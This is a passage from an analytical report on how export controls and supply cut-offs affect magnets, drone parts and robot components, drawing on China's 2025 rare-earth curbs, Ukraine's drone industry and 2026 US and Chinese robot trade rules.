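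China's exports of rare earth magnets fell by about three-quarters in two months. The table combines Chinese customs figures from Reuters' *China's exports of rare earth magnets to the US skyrocket in June* (2025), the metals-market information company SMM (2025) and Kitco (2025). The first-quarter average and the April figure are calculated from the other months and totals.

| 2025 | Magnet exports (tonnes) | Share of first-quarter average |
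|---|---|---|
| January–March average | 5,090 | 100% |
| April | 2,630 | 52% |
| May | 1,238 | 24% |
| June | 3,188 | 63% |
| July | 5,577 | 110% |

China's rare-earth magnet exports fell in May to their lowest level since February 2020, according to The Exchange Asia's *China's Rare Earth Magnet Exports Plunge 53% in May*. Part of the fall was probably unintended. All rare-earth magnets have the same customs code, SMM explains, so officials could not tell from the paperwork which ones needed a licence. They held shipments while they checked, which probably delayed many magnets that did not need one.

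Total exports of rare earths, by contrast, rose 23% in May to their highest level in a year, according to Reuters' *China's rare earth exports jump 23pc in May despite export curbs* (2025). The total includes many unrestricted products, so it did not show the severe shortage of magnets.

American buyers lost more supply than most. S&P Global's *Chinese exports of rare earth magnets rebound in July* (2025) reports that China sent 619 tonnes of magnets to the United States in July, 75.5% more than in June. Reuters' *China Rare-Earth Magnet Exports Septuple in June* (2025) reports that June's shipments were more than seven times May's. May's shipments were therefore at most about 50 tonnes, around 8% of July's.

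From April to June, China exported about 8,200 tonnes less than it would have at the first-quarter rate, a shortfall equal to 1.6 months of normal exports. A factory whose deliveries followed the average could therefore have kept running with about seven weeks' stock. Many factories evidently had less stock or waited longer than average for a licence. Reuters reported that several European car-parts plants stopped production around the beginning of June, and that some carmakers outside China halted part of their output. Fortune (2025) also reports temporary stoppages at factories in the United States.

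Manufacturers had little time to find substitutes. They could avoid the licence by using magnets without dysprosium or terbium, but they would have to be sure the motor stayed cool enough, and the magnets could still be held at customs.

Exports recovered mainly because China approved more licences. It agreed to do so at talks in London in June, in return for the United States lifting some of its own restrictions. By July, magnet exports were 5.7% higher than a year earlier. But the recovery depended on China's willingness to keep approving licences, and that October it announced wider controls.

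Elon Musk told investors in April 2025 that the licensing rule had also disrupted production of Tesla's humanoid robot, Optimus, and that China wanted assurances that the magnets were not for military use. He did not say how many robots Tesla had been unable to build. Tesla was still developing Optimus at the time, so it is hard to separate delays caused by the rule from other delays.

Tesla had trouble getting permission to buy magnets for Optimus, although the world had plenty of them. Even in May, China exported enough for at least 275,000 humanoids, assuming each needs 4.5 kg, the highest estimate. Total exports are therefore a poor guide to whether a company that needs only a few tonnes will get any.

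### Comparing the cases

The table includes German oil because it shows what happened when an attacker kept up the pressure.

| Case | Supply lost | Stocks | Main substitutes | Time to recover | Effect on final output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| German bearings, 1943 | About a third at first | Substantial | Plain bearings, Swedish imports | About a year | Too small to measure |
| German synthetic oil, 1944 | About 95% by September | About six months | Very few | Never recovered | Tanks and aircraft short of fuel |
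| American rubber, 1942 | 97% | Under ten months at the 1941 rate | Less driving, synthetic rubber | About two years | Arms output kept growing until 1943, but tyres were scarce |
| Rare earths to Japan, 2010 | Most direct shipments from China | Uncertain | Leaner alloys, other catalysts, indirect imports | About two months for shipments, longer for prices | Apparently small |
| Chinese magnets, 2025 | 76% in the worst month | Too small at some factories | Few in the time available | Three to four months | Some car and parts plants stopped |

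Buyers in these cases adapted in a similar order. They drew on stocks and gave up less important uses within weeks, changed designs over the following months, and took a year or more to replace lost production on a large scale. Whether they had enough time depended on how long the other side kept disrupting supply. The Americans stopped bombing Schweinfurt for four months, and China resumed shipments in both rare-earth disputes. The rubber and oil losses lasted much longer and did much more harm.

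A brief refusal by joint makers would therefore achieve little against the pump workshop, which could wait or use spares. A refusal lasting years would be harder to survive, but most of these cases are poor evidence of its effects because the pressure ended too soon. None of the cut-offs stopped all activity. Even Germany, with almost no synthetic oil, launched a major offensive in December 1944, though it counted on capturing Allied fuel.

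The workshop cannot ration a whole economy or assign 350,000 people to repairs, as Germany did. But it also needs far less than these buyers did. The United States had to find hundreds of thousands of tons of rubber a year, while a few crates of joints could keep the workshop going for years.

Five episodes are too few to support a general rule, and they are not a random sample. Historians and journalists study cut-offs that were dramatic or had surprising results. They would be much less likely to study a small company that quietly closed because it could not get a part, or one that switched suppliers in a week without anyone noticing. This selection could make cut-offs look either more or less damaging than they usually are.

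None of the buyers had a highly capable AI system. Such a system might have redesigned German equipment or planned the synthetic rubber factories much faster than people did. But it could not have made guayule mature in less than four years, and it would still have needed builders and materials for the factories.

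## What does the drone war in Ukraine show?

Ukraine and Russia have built huge numbers of small drones since Russia's full-scale invasion in February 2022, even though suppliers and foreign governments have tried to keep parts from one side or the other. The war is a strong test of whether withholding parts stops machines from acting, because software does a growing share of the drones' steering and both sides depend heavily on Chinese parts. Most attack drones also fly only once, so their makers need a constant supply of new motors, batteries and cameras, whereas a factory robot keeps its joints for years.

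The main type is the first-person-view (FPV) drone, a small aircraft with four rotors and an explosive charge. Its pilot steers it while wearing goggles that show video from its camera. Some FPV drones cost less than $500, according to *Drones* (Tollast, 2025), a paper for the British defence institute RUSI. Such figures often leave out labour, the explosive and the pilot's equipment.

Ukraine assembled about 600,000 FPV drones in 2023. By 2025 it was making more than 200,000 a month, or at least 2.4 million a year, according to Savchii, Kostiuk and colleagues, who studied the industry for a Ukrainian defence research centre. An analyst interviewed in ChinaTalk's *How Ukraine Scaled to Millions of Drones* says the country can now make up to 5 million a year and assembles 99% of its drones itself. Savchii and colleagues cite an estimate that its manufacturers could make up to 10 million drones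 a year with enough orders.

Russian output is harder to establish. Tollast says drone use on both sides grew from tens of thousands a month in 2022 to hundreds of thousands a month in 2024. In September 2025 Denys Shmyhal, then Ukraine's defence minister, said Ukraine had to make 400,000 drones a month to compete with Russia.

### The parts and where they come from

A small attack drone has fewer kinds of parts than a robot arm:

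- Four electric motors turn the propellers directly, without gearboxes.
- A battery pack powers them.
- A flight controller keeps the drone level and turns the pilot's commands into motor speeds. Separate electronics, the speed controllers, feed current to the motors.
- A camera shows the pilot the way. Thermal cameras, which detect heat, work at night.
- A radio link carries commands and video. Some drones instead unwind a thin optical fibre behind them, which jamming cannot interrupt.
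- A computing module in some drones analyses the video and helps to steer.

The table shows Savchii and colleagues' estimates of how much of each part Ukraine made for itself in late 2025. The percentages are rough because component makers reported their own output and estimated the size of the market themselves.

| Part | Ukrainian-made share | Price compared with imports | Main imported inputs |
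|---|---|---|---|
| Frame | 85% | Similar in bulk | Carbon fibre, mainly from China |
| Radio links | 70% for control, 55% for analogue video | Up to $500 for unusual frequencies, against about $100 | Chips and circuit boards |
| Flight and speed controllers | 25% | The same or up to 30% more | Chips and most circuit boards |
| Thermal camera | 14% | Up to 20% more | Sensors and lenses |
| Motors | 12% | No figure | Magnets and bearings |
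| Battery pack | No figure | Similar | Cells, mostly from China |

The figure for motors is consistent with the output of Motor-G, the largest Ukrainian maker. Motor-G makes about 100,000 motors a month, according to UNIAN's *Зроблено в Китаї*, which relays a Politico report. That is enough for 25,000 four-rotor drones a month, or about 12% of 200,000.

Russia depends on China even more. Ukraine's sanctions commissioner, Vladyslav Vlasiuk, says that about 70% of the components in Russian drones and missiles are Chinese (RBC-Ukraine, *Chinese components make up 70% of Russian drones and missiles*, 2025). His job gives him a reason to stress China's role, but independent experts quoted in AP's *The not-so-secret vulnerability in Ukraine's drone arsenal?* also said that Russia was more dependent.

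### What China's restrictions did

China has tightened its export controls on drones and drone parts several times since 2023, most recently in summer 2026. According to AP, Ukrainian companies can no longer buy some motors, cameras, infrared equipment and long-range civilian drones directly from Chinese firms. They buy through middlemen in other countries instead, and one executive admitted that companies also change the product descriptions on government paperwork.

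These detours cause delays and add expense. Tollast cites reports that some components had tripled in price by early 2024, when Ukraine and Russia were bidding against each other for the same parts. The Snake Island Institute, the research centre behind Savchii's study, says production lines stalled because they lacked parts that cost pennies. Companies also stockpiled parts. Ukraine imported nearly 56 million lithium-ion batteries in 2024, nine times as many as in 2021, though part of that increase must come from growth in drone production.

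Even so, Ukraine's FPV output at least quadrupled between 2023 and 2025. China's controls made drones more expensive and slower to build, but they were widely evaded. In the first half of 2024, China's direct shipments of drones to Ukraine were worth only about $200,000, 1/72 of the value of its shipments to Russia. Yet a few months earlier, Shmyhal, then prime minister, had claimed that Ukraine was buying 60% of the output of DJI, a Chinese company that officially does not supply the war. He may have exaggerated, but most of Ukraine's Chinese drones clearly arrived indirectly.

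Ukraine replaced the simplest imported drone parts first. F-Drones began in 2023 with only Chinese components, according to DroneXL (2026). Within a year it was using Ukrainian frames and antennas, and by 2025 it was making its own flight controllers, speed controllers, radio modems and video transmitters. The Kyiv Independent reports that Russian missile and drone attacks have kept much of Ukraine's military production in small workshops.

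Thermal cameras have proved much harder to make. Ukrainian firms design their own, but they cannot make the sensors or the lenses, which contain germanium from China. Andrii Taganskyi, an executive at the camera maker Odd Systems, told AP that Europe makes about 600,000 thermal sensors a year, only 15% of the 4 million Ukraine needs.

Politico found that non-Chinese thermal cameras cost three to five times as much as Chinese ones, which seems to contradict the 20% in the table. The figures probably differ because many Ukrainian cameras contain Chinese sensors and lenses, so they are not fully independent of Chinese supply. A drone without a thermal camera can still fly by day. Russia has also used cameras that amplify moonlight and starlight, although these came from a Hong Kong company.

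Nobody knows what would happen if China cut off all drone parts, because it has never done so. Oleksandr Yakovenko of TAF Industries, a large Ukrainian drone maker, estimates that using only Western parts could raise costs by as much as 60% and cut production by a similar amount. With a fixed budget, a 60% rise in cost would by itself cut production by 37.5%. The rest of the fall is presumably due to Western suppliers' limited capacity.

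If Yakovenko is right, Ukraine's output would fall from 200,000 FPV drones a month to about 80,000, which is still more than it averaged in 2023. The loss could be larger, because Western suppliers rely on Chinese materials that China could withhold at the same time.

### Ukrainian parts from imported materials

Estimates of the share of Chinese parts in Ukrainian drones depend on what is counted. The share fell from almost all in 2022 to about 38% in 2025, according to New York Times figures cited by the Kyiv Post. Some firms still reported up to 40% in June 2026, according to RBC-Ukraine's *Ukraine's arms makers reveal the defense sector's most critical shortage* (2026). Vyriy, one of the largest makers, told AP that 70% to 80% of its components are now Ukrainian and that nearly 90% were Chinese three years ago.

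Customs data show a steeper fall in the share of Ukraine's imported drone parts that came directly from China, from nearly 90% at the start of 2024 to 28% in the first eight months of 2026. But AP points out that many parts recorded as Polish or Czech very likely came from Chinese factories. The other figures probably understate dependence on China too, because a motor wound in Ukraine can count as Ukrainian even if its magnets are Chinese.

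Ukraine has therefore moved its dependence from finished parts to the materials and small components inside them. It still imports battery cells, motor magnets, bearings, carbon fibre, chips and thermal sensors. The shift affects how quickly a cut-off would hurt. A factory that buys cells and magnets can stockpile them and use them in several designs, whereas finished motors fit only certain drones. Local makers can also redesign a part within days, according to a Ukrainian analyst whom AP interviewed, while changes through foreign suppliers can take months.

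Price explains some of the remaining dependence. Component makers told Savchii and colleagues they could expand but lacked orders, because drone makers preferred cheaper Chinese parts. Without orders, the component makers cannot afford the equipment that would lower their prices. Savchii and colleagues estimate that Ukrainian firms could raise their share of flight electronics from 25% to 75% within a year, and of motors from 12% to 50%. These estimates come from an industry that wants subsidies, and the motors would still need Chinese magnets.

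The European Union has accepted that money alone cannot solve the problem quickly. It lends Ukraine money for drones on the condition that no more than 35% of their components by value come from outside approved countries. In April 2026 the European Commission granted an exception because Ukrainian and European manufacturers could not supply enough parts in time, according to CNA's *China’s grip on drone components complicates Europe’s defence self-reliance*. The Commission did not mention China, but the Financial Times reported that the exception was for Chinese parts. The exception is better evidence of scarcity than the makers' complaints, because the Commission wanted the money to go to European and Ukrainian suppliers.

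### Optical fibre: a shortage and a refusal together

Optical fibre has become scarce for everyone. The price of the type that drones use rose from about $4 to $29 a kilometre in less than three months in early 2026, Vyriy said in EMPR.media's *Ukraine Faces Optical Fiber Shortage*. AI data centres were also buying large amounts of fibre. After one Ukrainian company had paid for an order at $5 a kilometre, the Chinese factory told it to pay another $20 a kilometre or take a refund.

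At $30 a kilometre, the fibre for a drone with a 30-kilometre range costs about $900, more than many complete FPV drones. Fakti.bg's *Optical-fiber cables for drones have become seven times more expensive*, which relays a Financial Times report, notes that a Starlink satellite terminal costs about $300. Ordinary radio is cheaper still. Ukraine was using more than 50,000 fibre drones a month, perhaps a quarter of its FPV output, so most of its FPV drones already did without fibre. But radio drones are easier to jam, so more of them miss.

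Some Chinese companies also refuse to sell fibre to Ukraine, a representative of the drone maker BlueBird Tech said in an interview reported in Tom's Hardware's *AI data centers trigger massive fiber optic cable shortage*. In August 2025 Ukraine reportedly bought only 72 miles (116 km) of fibre directly from Chinese suppliers, enough for about a dozen drones carrying 10 km each. Most Ukrainian makers order Chinese fibre through middlemen in the Gulf states, according to Digi24's *O componentă esențială folosită pe frontul din Ucraina și-a dublat prețul*. These middlemen can supply makers that Chinese companies refuse to sell to, but they can't shield them from a world shortage, because they pay the high price too and add their own margin.

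Russia's only optical fibre plant could make about 4 million kilometres a year until Ukrainian drones struck it in April and May 2025. Western sanctions had already cut off American, Japanese and Italian fibre. Russia now depends entirely on China, but it still gets roughly a tenth of the world's fibre output because China, a very large supplier, kept selling.

### Skydio's batteries

Skydio, the largest American drone maker, is a clearer case of denial because China singled it out. China imposed sanctions on the company on 10 October 2024 over sales to Taiwan, the Kyiv Post reports. Skydio's only customer in Taiwan was the National Fire Agency, according to *China's Sanctions on Skydio*, a letter to customers from its chief executive, Adam Bry. Skydio had moved most of its supply chain out of China, but its batteries still all came from one factory there. Chang and Wu, in *US drone maker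 Skydio faces battery crisis amid China sanctions*, identify the supplier as a subsidiary of the Japanese company TDK in the city of Dongguan. The factory had to obey Chinese orders despite its Japanese ownership.

Skydio had a substantial stock of batteries and was already looking for other suppliers, but Bry expected none to start deliveries until the following spring. To make the stock last, the company shipped each drone with one battery instead of a full set, so customers could not swap in a fresh battery and take off again straight away. Skydio extended their warranties and software licences to make up for the delay.

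Many companies make lithium batteries, which McKinsey rates as a low-risk part for humanoid robots. Skydio still ran short of them because it had only one supplier and a new one needed months to get ready. An input that is plentiful worldwide can therefore be scarce for one buyer for half a year. Skydio survived and now advertises more than 10,000 public-safety flights by its drones at the 2026 football World Cup.

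### Sanctions on Russia and the computers in its drones

Western governments have restricted sales of electronics to Russia and punished some dealers who get round the rules. In April 2023, for example, the US Treasury sanctioned Aeromotus, a company in the United Arab Emirates that sold DJI drones to Russian importers. But Tollast describes Russia's supply at the time as mostly unrestricted. Western controls seem mainly to have pushed Russia towards China. Vlasiuk says the Chinese share of components in Russian drones and missiles has grown since the invasion began.

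Sanctions do not reliably keep flight-controller chips out of Russian drones because the chips are widely used and hard to trace. Ukraine's defence ministry found an STM32 processor, designed by the European company STMicroelectronics, in a Russian Molniya drone. Many ordinary civilian products contain chips from the same family, so a sale attracts little notice. STMicroelectronics has also expanded production in China, and the Chinese company ArteryTek makes a comparable processor. Even honest manufacturers struggle to trace such parts. In a 2024 American survey of 200 companies, 44% could not tell whether their products contained chips from Chinese factories.

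Russia has also found a source of computing modules. Some of its FPV drones carry an Orange Pi, a Chinese single-board computer often used as a cheaper alternative to the British Raspberry Pi. Such boards can help a drone steer itself, though they are far less powerful than the data-centre chips that American export controls target. Tollast doesn't report what Russia pays for them or how long it took to adopt them, so the sanctions may have caused costs and delays that are hard to see from outside.

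### What on-board guidance adds

Guidance software can lock a drone on to a target in its camera's view and keep it flying towards the target if jamming cuts the link to the pilot. Some systems also navigate without satellite signals or radio. This makes jamming less effective and reduces the training pilots need.

Only a small percentage of the drones in the war can lock on to a target by themselves. Tollast attributes this to the difficulty of training the vision software. One of the larger deals, announced in 2025, was for 33,000 guidance kits from Auterion, a US-based company that makes its flight computers in Texas and Kyiv. The kits would equip about five days' worth of Ukraine's FPV drone production.

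FPV flights typically succeed about 30% of the time, according to Tollast, though the rate depends on weather, tactics and the pilot's training. He gives no separate rate for drones with on-board guidance, so the benefit of guidance is uncertain. Both sides want it because it could reduce the number of drones they need. If guidance raised the success rate from 30% to 60%, an army would need half as many drones for the same number of hits, and so half as many motors, batteries and cameras. Better software can therefore make up for scarce hardware, as long as the computing module costs less than the drones it saves.

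### Cheap drones and demanding robots

Drones tolerate poor parts much better than most robots would. In 2024, a Ukrainian brigade had thousands of drones with a faulty video transmitter, according to the Kyiv Independent's *Ukraine builds drone parts at home as China weaponizes supply chain*. Defects were common in Chinese imports, but the drones were usually cheap enough to be worth repairing or replacing. Some Chinese suppliers found it cheaper to replace faulty parts than to test each batch. A weapon that fails 70% of the time can still be useful if it costs $500 and its target costs millions, whereas a robot arm that ruined 70% of the pumps it worked on would waste most of its materials.

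Robots also have to last much longer than drones. An arm that works two eight-hour shifts a day, 250 days a year, runs for 4,000 hours, as long as 8,000 half-hour drone flights. Bearings that survive one flight may fail in the arm within days. A humanoid or a heavy industrial arm also needs more force and precision, and a failure can injure someone nearby.

Small drones also have none of the strain-wave gears, roller screws or force sensors that McKinsey ranks among the riskiest parts for humanoids. Ukraine's success with frames, motors and circuit boards is therefore weak evidence of how quickly anyone could replace a precision gear. Both machines need strong magnets, though, and Ukraine still depends on Chinese ones.

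Dedicated hobbyists can build a drone motor by hand, so a workshop that needs a dozen may not need a factory. Allan Evans, who runs the American drone company Unusual Machines, told Tollast that the hard part was making 10,000 identical motors at a low enough price. This supports the view that denying access to parts limits large fleets more than single machines, at least for parts as simple as a drone motor.

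Ukraine also had advantages that few buyers share. It has more than 900 drone makers, government grants and billions of euros in foreign loans, and because it is at war, its army buys almost everything that works. The United States began expanding its drone industry in 2020, an effort Bethel and colleagues describe as still incomplete. A private buyer, whether a person or an AI system, could not count on such help, but might need only a few motors and a middleman willing to sell them.

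## How are governments using and countering control over robot parts?

China and the United States have both restricted trade in robots and robot parts since October 2025, citing national security. China controls what its companies may sell abroad, while the United States mainly controls which foreign robots may enter its market. Only the Chinese measures could deny parts to a buyer such as the pump workshop. The American measures stop people from buying robots that foreign companies are willing to sell them.

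### China's October 2025 rare-earth rules

On 9 October 2025 China's Ministry of Commerce added five rare earths to the seven that had needed export licences since April. According to Mondaq's *PRC Announces New Export Controls On Rare Earth And Battery Materials* (2025), the ministry also restricted the equipment and know-how for processing rare earths, along with some battery materials and superhard materials.

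The ministry also claimed authority over some goods made outside China. From 1 December 2025, a foreign company would have needed a Chinese licence to sell certain products if controlled Chinese rare earths made up at least 0.1% of their value. The ministry would probably have refused licences for sales to military buyers, companies on Chinese control lists, and firms at least half owned by those companies.

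Jones Day's *China Imposes Extraterritorial Export Control Measures Over Rare Earth Items* (2025) reports that the ministry explained the rule by saying foreigners had been passing Chinese rare earths on to military users. The rule would have given China legal grounds to punish resale through third countries, which is how Ukrainian drone makers get Chinese parts.

Accounts differ on how much the 0.1% rule would have covered. Tom's Hardware's *China suspends rare-earth export control measures* (2025) says it applied to any technology that contained enough of the materials. Mondaq's legal summary says it covered only a published list of rare-earth items. On that narrower reading, a magnet might have needed a licence even if the finished robot containing it did not.

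The rule has never taken effect. President Trump responded to it by threatening a 100% tariff, then met President Xi in South Korea at the end of October. On 7 November 2025 China suspended the October measures for a year. The April licensing requirements for seven rare earths and their magnets stayed in force, according to Antena 3's *China suspendă mai multe restricții în exportul de pământuri rare* (2025). In November 2026 China extended the suspension by only two months, to 10 January 2027, according to The Straits Times' *China extends suspension of new rare earth controls until January* (2026).

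China has also suspended, until 27 January, a separate ban on selling gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States. Bonnie Glaser of the German Marshall Fund, an American policy institute, told VOA that general licensing requirements remain and that China still prohibits sales to American military users (*China extends suspension period for its ban on export of critical minerals*, 2026). The wider trade truce also expires on 10 January. The day after the minerals announcement, the United States announced plans for a new 20% tariff on China. A two-month extension gives buyers time to stock up on magnets, but is far too short to build a magnet factory.

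### The American bar on new foreign robots

On 28 July 2026 the US Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which authorises communications equipment, added foreign-made "advanced robotic devices" to its Covered List of equipment that poses a security risk. New models of listed equipment cannot get FCC authorisation, and without it nobody may import, market or sell them in the United States.

The bar applies to ground robots that weigh more than 4.4 pounds (2 kg), sense their surroundings, connect to a network and can work at a distance from their operator, according to Mondaq's *FCC Adds Advanced Robotic Devices To The Covered List* (2026). Humanoids, robot dogs and many warehouse vehicles fit this description. Robot vacuum cleaners and lawn mowers do too, according to The National Law Review's *FCC Adds Foreign-Produced Advanced Robotic Devices to the Covered List* (2026). Fixed industrial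 arms are exempt, so the pump workshop could still import one.

To count as American, a robot must be made in the United States, and American components must make up more than 65% of its total component cost. The threshold rises to 75% in 2029. Many robots that American companies assemble will fail this test. Actuators account for 40% to 60% of a humanoid's material cost, so a humanoid with imported actuators fails even if all its other parts are American. The owner's nationality is irrelevant, so Boston Dynamics' Korean parent company does not count against its robots, though Korean actuators would.

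The government says it is concerned that foreign states could use these robots to spy on Americans or take control of the robots remotely, according to the FCC's *Public Safety and Homeland Security Bureau Announces Addition of Foreign-Produced Power Inverters* (2026). The National Law Review describes a case in which somebody gained remote access to foreign-made robots in American homes, reportedly as many as 7,000.

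The bar leaves many robots on the market. Companies can still import and sell models that the FCC authorised before 28 July, according to the agency's fact sheet. Manufacturers can keep issuing certain software updates until at least January 2029, according to Mintz's *White House Issues Proclamation On Robotics* (2026). The Department of War (formerly the Department of Defense) can also exempt new models.

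By 26 October seven companies, none of them Chinese, had won exemptions. The first two were the Swedish lawn-mower maker Husqvarna and ANSCER Robotics, an Indian maker of warehouse robots. Steptoe's *FCC Announces Further Covered List Conditional Approvals* (2026) lists the five that followed, four American and one South Korean. Applicants must submit a plan for moving production to the United States, and the first two exemptions last only as long as the companies follow their plans, according to Steptoe's *FCC Conditional Approvals For Advanced Robots Show A Path Forward For Manufacturers* (2026).

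### The October 2026 finding on industrial robots

On 28 October 2026 Trump agreed with a Commerce Department finding that imports of robots, industrial machinery and their parts threaten national security. Section 232 of a 1962 trade law lets a president impose tariffs or quotas after such a finding. Trump instead ordered talks with trading partners, and officials must report on them by about 26 April 2027. This was the third Section 232 investigation in three months to end in talks, according to The Vanguard USA's *Trump picks trade talks over tariffs on robotics imports* (2026).

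The finding includes the fixed arms that the FCC left out. American car and aerospace companies often buy their large arms from FANUC, ABB, Yaskawa and KUKA, which are based in Japan, Switzerland and Germany. No American company makes comparable heavy arms, according to TecnoAndroid's *Robot industriali, Trump li dichiara minaccia alla sicurezza USA* (2026).

The Commerce Department also found that the United States makes less of this equipment than it uses, even though some of its manufacturing capacity is idle, according to Mayer Brown's *President Trump Issues Proclamation On Imports Of Robotics, Industrial Machinery* (2026). The idle capacity suggests that high prices or a limited product range, not just a lack of factories, hold American producers back.

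### China's licences for legged robots and their joints

China's rules of 30 November 2026 are its most direct control on robot parts so far. From 29 December, exporters will need a licence for a legged robot that meets any one of several criteria, according to Global Times (2026), a Chinese state newspaper. Some criteria are the same for all controlled robots: a loaded weight of at least 80 kg with batteries or 65 kg without, stable operation at 55°C or above or at −30°C or below, and radio or satellite communication. The others depend on whether the robot's legs have wheels:

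| Ability | Legged robot | Wheel-legged robot |
|---|---|---|
| Speed | 20 km/h | 25 km/h |
| Range | 15 km | 25 km |
| Jump | 60 cm | 100 cm |
| Obstacle it can climb | 30 cm | 80 cm |

The communication criterion probably doesn't count ordinary Wi-Fi, which almost every modern robot has, since the Reuters report in CNA's *China imposes export controls on certain robots, Unitree shares plunge* refers to "specified" communication capabilities. According to the same report, Unitree's B2, a four-legged industrial robot, exceeds the speed threshold.

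Many humanoids seem to fall outside the hardware controls, although The Straits Times described the rules as curbs on humanoids. The controls exclude robots with one or two legs unless those robots could be assembled into a controlled machine. UBTECH, which makes humanoids, said the rules would not directly affect its business.

An integrated joint needs a licence only if it was designed specifically for a controlled robot, has a maximum torque above 200 N·m, and has a torque density above 100 N·m per kilogram. A torque of 200 N·m is enough to hold about 40 kg at the end of a half-metre forearm, ignoring the forearm's own weight. The table applies the two numerical limits to invented joints, assuming all were designed for controlled robots.

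| Maximum torque | Weight | Torque density | Licence needed? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 37.5 N·m | 1.5 kg | 25 N·m/kg | No |
| 150 N·m | 1 kg | 150 N·m/kg | No |
| 250 N·m | 2.4 kg | 104 N·m/kg | Yes |
| 250 N·m | 2.6 kg | 96 N·m/kg | No |
| 400 N·m | 5 kg | 80 N·m/kg | No |

The first joint is the pump workshop's elbow, which is far below both limits. The third and fourth are equally strong, but the rule doesn't cover the fourth because it is 200 grams heavier. A Chinese manufacturer could therefore sell a slightly heavier version abroad without a licence. The extra weight would matter in a fast-running robot but hardly at all in an arm on a bench. The rule also doesn't cover joints designed for a different kind of machine. Global Times does not mention controls on separate motors, gears or encoders.

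The restrictions on software and know-how are broader because they have no performance thresholds. They cover four kinds of software for legged robots: operating systems, simulators, platforms that connect robots to remote computers, and systems for collecting data and training models. They also cover ten areas of technology, including dexterous hands, navigation and the coordination of robot swarms. The only exemption that Global Times reports is for motion-control technology used in basic research. It is unclear whether officials will require a licence for software already installed on a robot whose hardware needs none. If they do, the rules will affect many more humanoids than the hardware limits alone.

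### What analysts expect

Analysts at the bank Citi expect no immediate impact on China's humanoid supply chain. They think Unitree could be among the companies that suffer most, because it earns about 40% of its revenue abroad. Unitree's shares fell 8% on 1 December. Shares in the gear maker Leaderdrive fell 5.2%, though the published rules control joints, not gears. The ministry says it will approve applications that meet the requirements.

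Others are more worried about what China could do with the licences. Jacob Feldgoise, an analyst at Georgetown University, told Bloomberg that China is "systematically identifying and controlling technologies" in which its firms play a key role. The Special Competitive Studies Project, an American research group, had warned in March 2026 that China could use its control of materials and cheap components to deprive young American robotics companies of hardware. The companies would then have to accept worse substitutes or long delays, according to a summary by the Ukrainian news site 24 Kanal.

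In 2025 a set of actuators for one humanoid cost about $22,000 from China and $58,000 on average from elsewhere, according to Morgan Stanley estimates in UA.News' *China to restrict exports of robots and components from December 29* (2026). A company that lost its Chinese supplier would pay about $36,000 more per robot. This could ruin a business that wants to sell humanoids for $20,000, as Elon Musk does, but a buyer who needed only one robot could probably afford the difference.

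Small buyers may also be hard to stop. Silicon Valley startups often bring Chinese parts home in suitcases, according to 24 Kanal, citing The Information. A joint that barely exceeds both of China's limits weighs about 2 kg, so ten would fit in a 20 kg suitcase. Carrying them out of China without a licence will be illegal from 29 December, but customs officers would have to find and recognise them.

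### Stockpiles, magnet plants and defence purchasing

Countries that depend on Chinese materials can stockpile them while China is still selling. In February 2026 the Trump administration announced Project Vault, a stockpile of critical minerals backed by a $10 billion loan from the US Export-Import Bank and almost $2 billion of private money. The minerals are of limited use to a robot maker unless someone outside China can turn them into magnets. Storing finished magnets or joints protects a robot maker more directly, but these may not fit its next design.

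New magnet plants last longer than a stockpile, but low rare-earth prices can make them a financial risk. When prices fell back after the 2010 dispute, there was less reason to build plants outside China. A price floor is meant to prevent this. Under a deal announced in July 2025, the US Department of Defense guaranteed the American mining company MP Materials $110 a kilogram for its neodymium-praseodymium for ten years. If the market price were $70, the department would pay the other $40. The department also agreed to buy $400 million of the company's shares.

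MP Materials planned a second magnet factory that would raise its total capacity to 10,000 tonnes a year, with production starting in 2028. That capacity is more than half of what all factories outside China make now, and enough for 2.5 million humanoids with 4 kg of magnets each. But robot makers would have to compete with carmakers and the military for the magnets, and the factory would start too late to help a company that loses its supply in January 2027.

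Defence purchasing rules create some guaranteed demand for magnet plants outside China. From 1 January 2027, US law bars the military, with some exceptions, from buying equipment that contains rare-earth magnets if any stage of their production, from mining onwards, took place in China. Contractors will have to pay for magnets from elsewhere even when Chinese ones are cheaper. However, the American defence industry buys so little rare-earth material that its orders alone are unlikely to support a large magnet industry. The ban also does not help civilian robot makers obtain magnets.

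### Europe's 2030 limit

The European Union has set a target that by 2030 no single outside country should supply more than 65% of its consumption of any strategic raw material. These materials include light and heavy rare earths. The Next Web says that Europe has almost no refining capacity to meet the target. From 2028, magnets above 0.2 kg will need a label, a digital record and a figure for recycled content.

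Europe's 65% target also looks ambitious because the IEA expects China to refine 70% of the world's magnet rare earths in 2035, even if planned projects open on time. Europe could still get less than 65% of its supply from China by buying an unusually large share of what other countries produce, but it would be competing with the United States and Japan for it. The target itself doesn't fund refineries or stop companies from buying the cheapest magnets.

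European companies are making more progress with joints. The German parts maker Schaeffler has agreed to supply more than half of the joint actuators for Humanoid, a London startup, to 2031. The planned deliveries total at least a million actuators. The Next Web points out that actuators assembled in Germany will still contain magnets refined in China. China could therefore halt Schaeffler's production of actuators by refusing to sell magnets, although refusing to sell joints would do Humanoid little harm.

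### Switching to other suppliers

Companies can also move their orders to friendlier countries, but this takes time. Mint's *While US-China agreement offers trade relief* (2026) cites research finding that the American tariffs of 2018 and 2019 made affected firms 82% more likely to drop a Chinese supplier, and that they took three years on average to find a new one elsewhere in Asia. It also cites McKinsey's estimate that American imports from China fell by $130 billion in 2025 and that other suppliers replaced about two-thirds of the loss. Laptops from Southeast Asia cost on average 20% more than those from China had.

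These figures cover goods in general. A laptop maker can choose from many assembly plants, but a robot maker looking for precise roller screws may find only a few suppliers with spare capacity. Bethel and her co-authors warn that a new supplier may itself buy parts from China. A company therefore has to check several layers of its supply chain to know whether it has reduced its dependence.

Robot designers could shorten the wait by making parts easier to exchange. Bethel and colleagues propose research on formal interfaces, which would state exactly what a robot's control software needs from each component. If the software needs only a certain torque and response time from an elbow, any joint that provides them would work. They also want designs that limit how much safety testing a company must repeat after changing a part. This would raise the elasticity of substitution without new magnet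 plants, but the researchers expect their whole agenda to take about a decade.

### Do import bans create a domestic industry?

Supporters of the FCC's bar can argue that it removes cheap foreign competition and gives manufacturers a reason to invest in the United States. The seven exemptions partly support this, because companies had to promise American production to get them. But several of those companies were already American, and their promises are not evidence that anyone has opened a new factory because of the bar.

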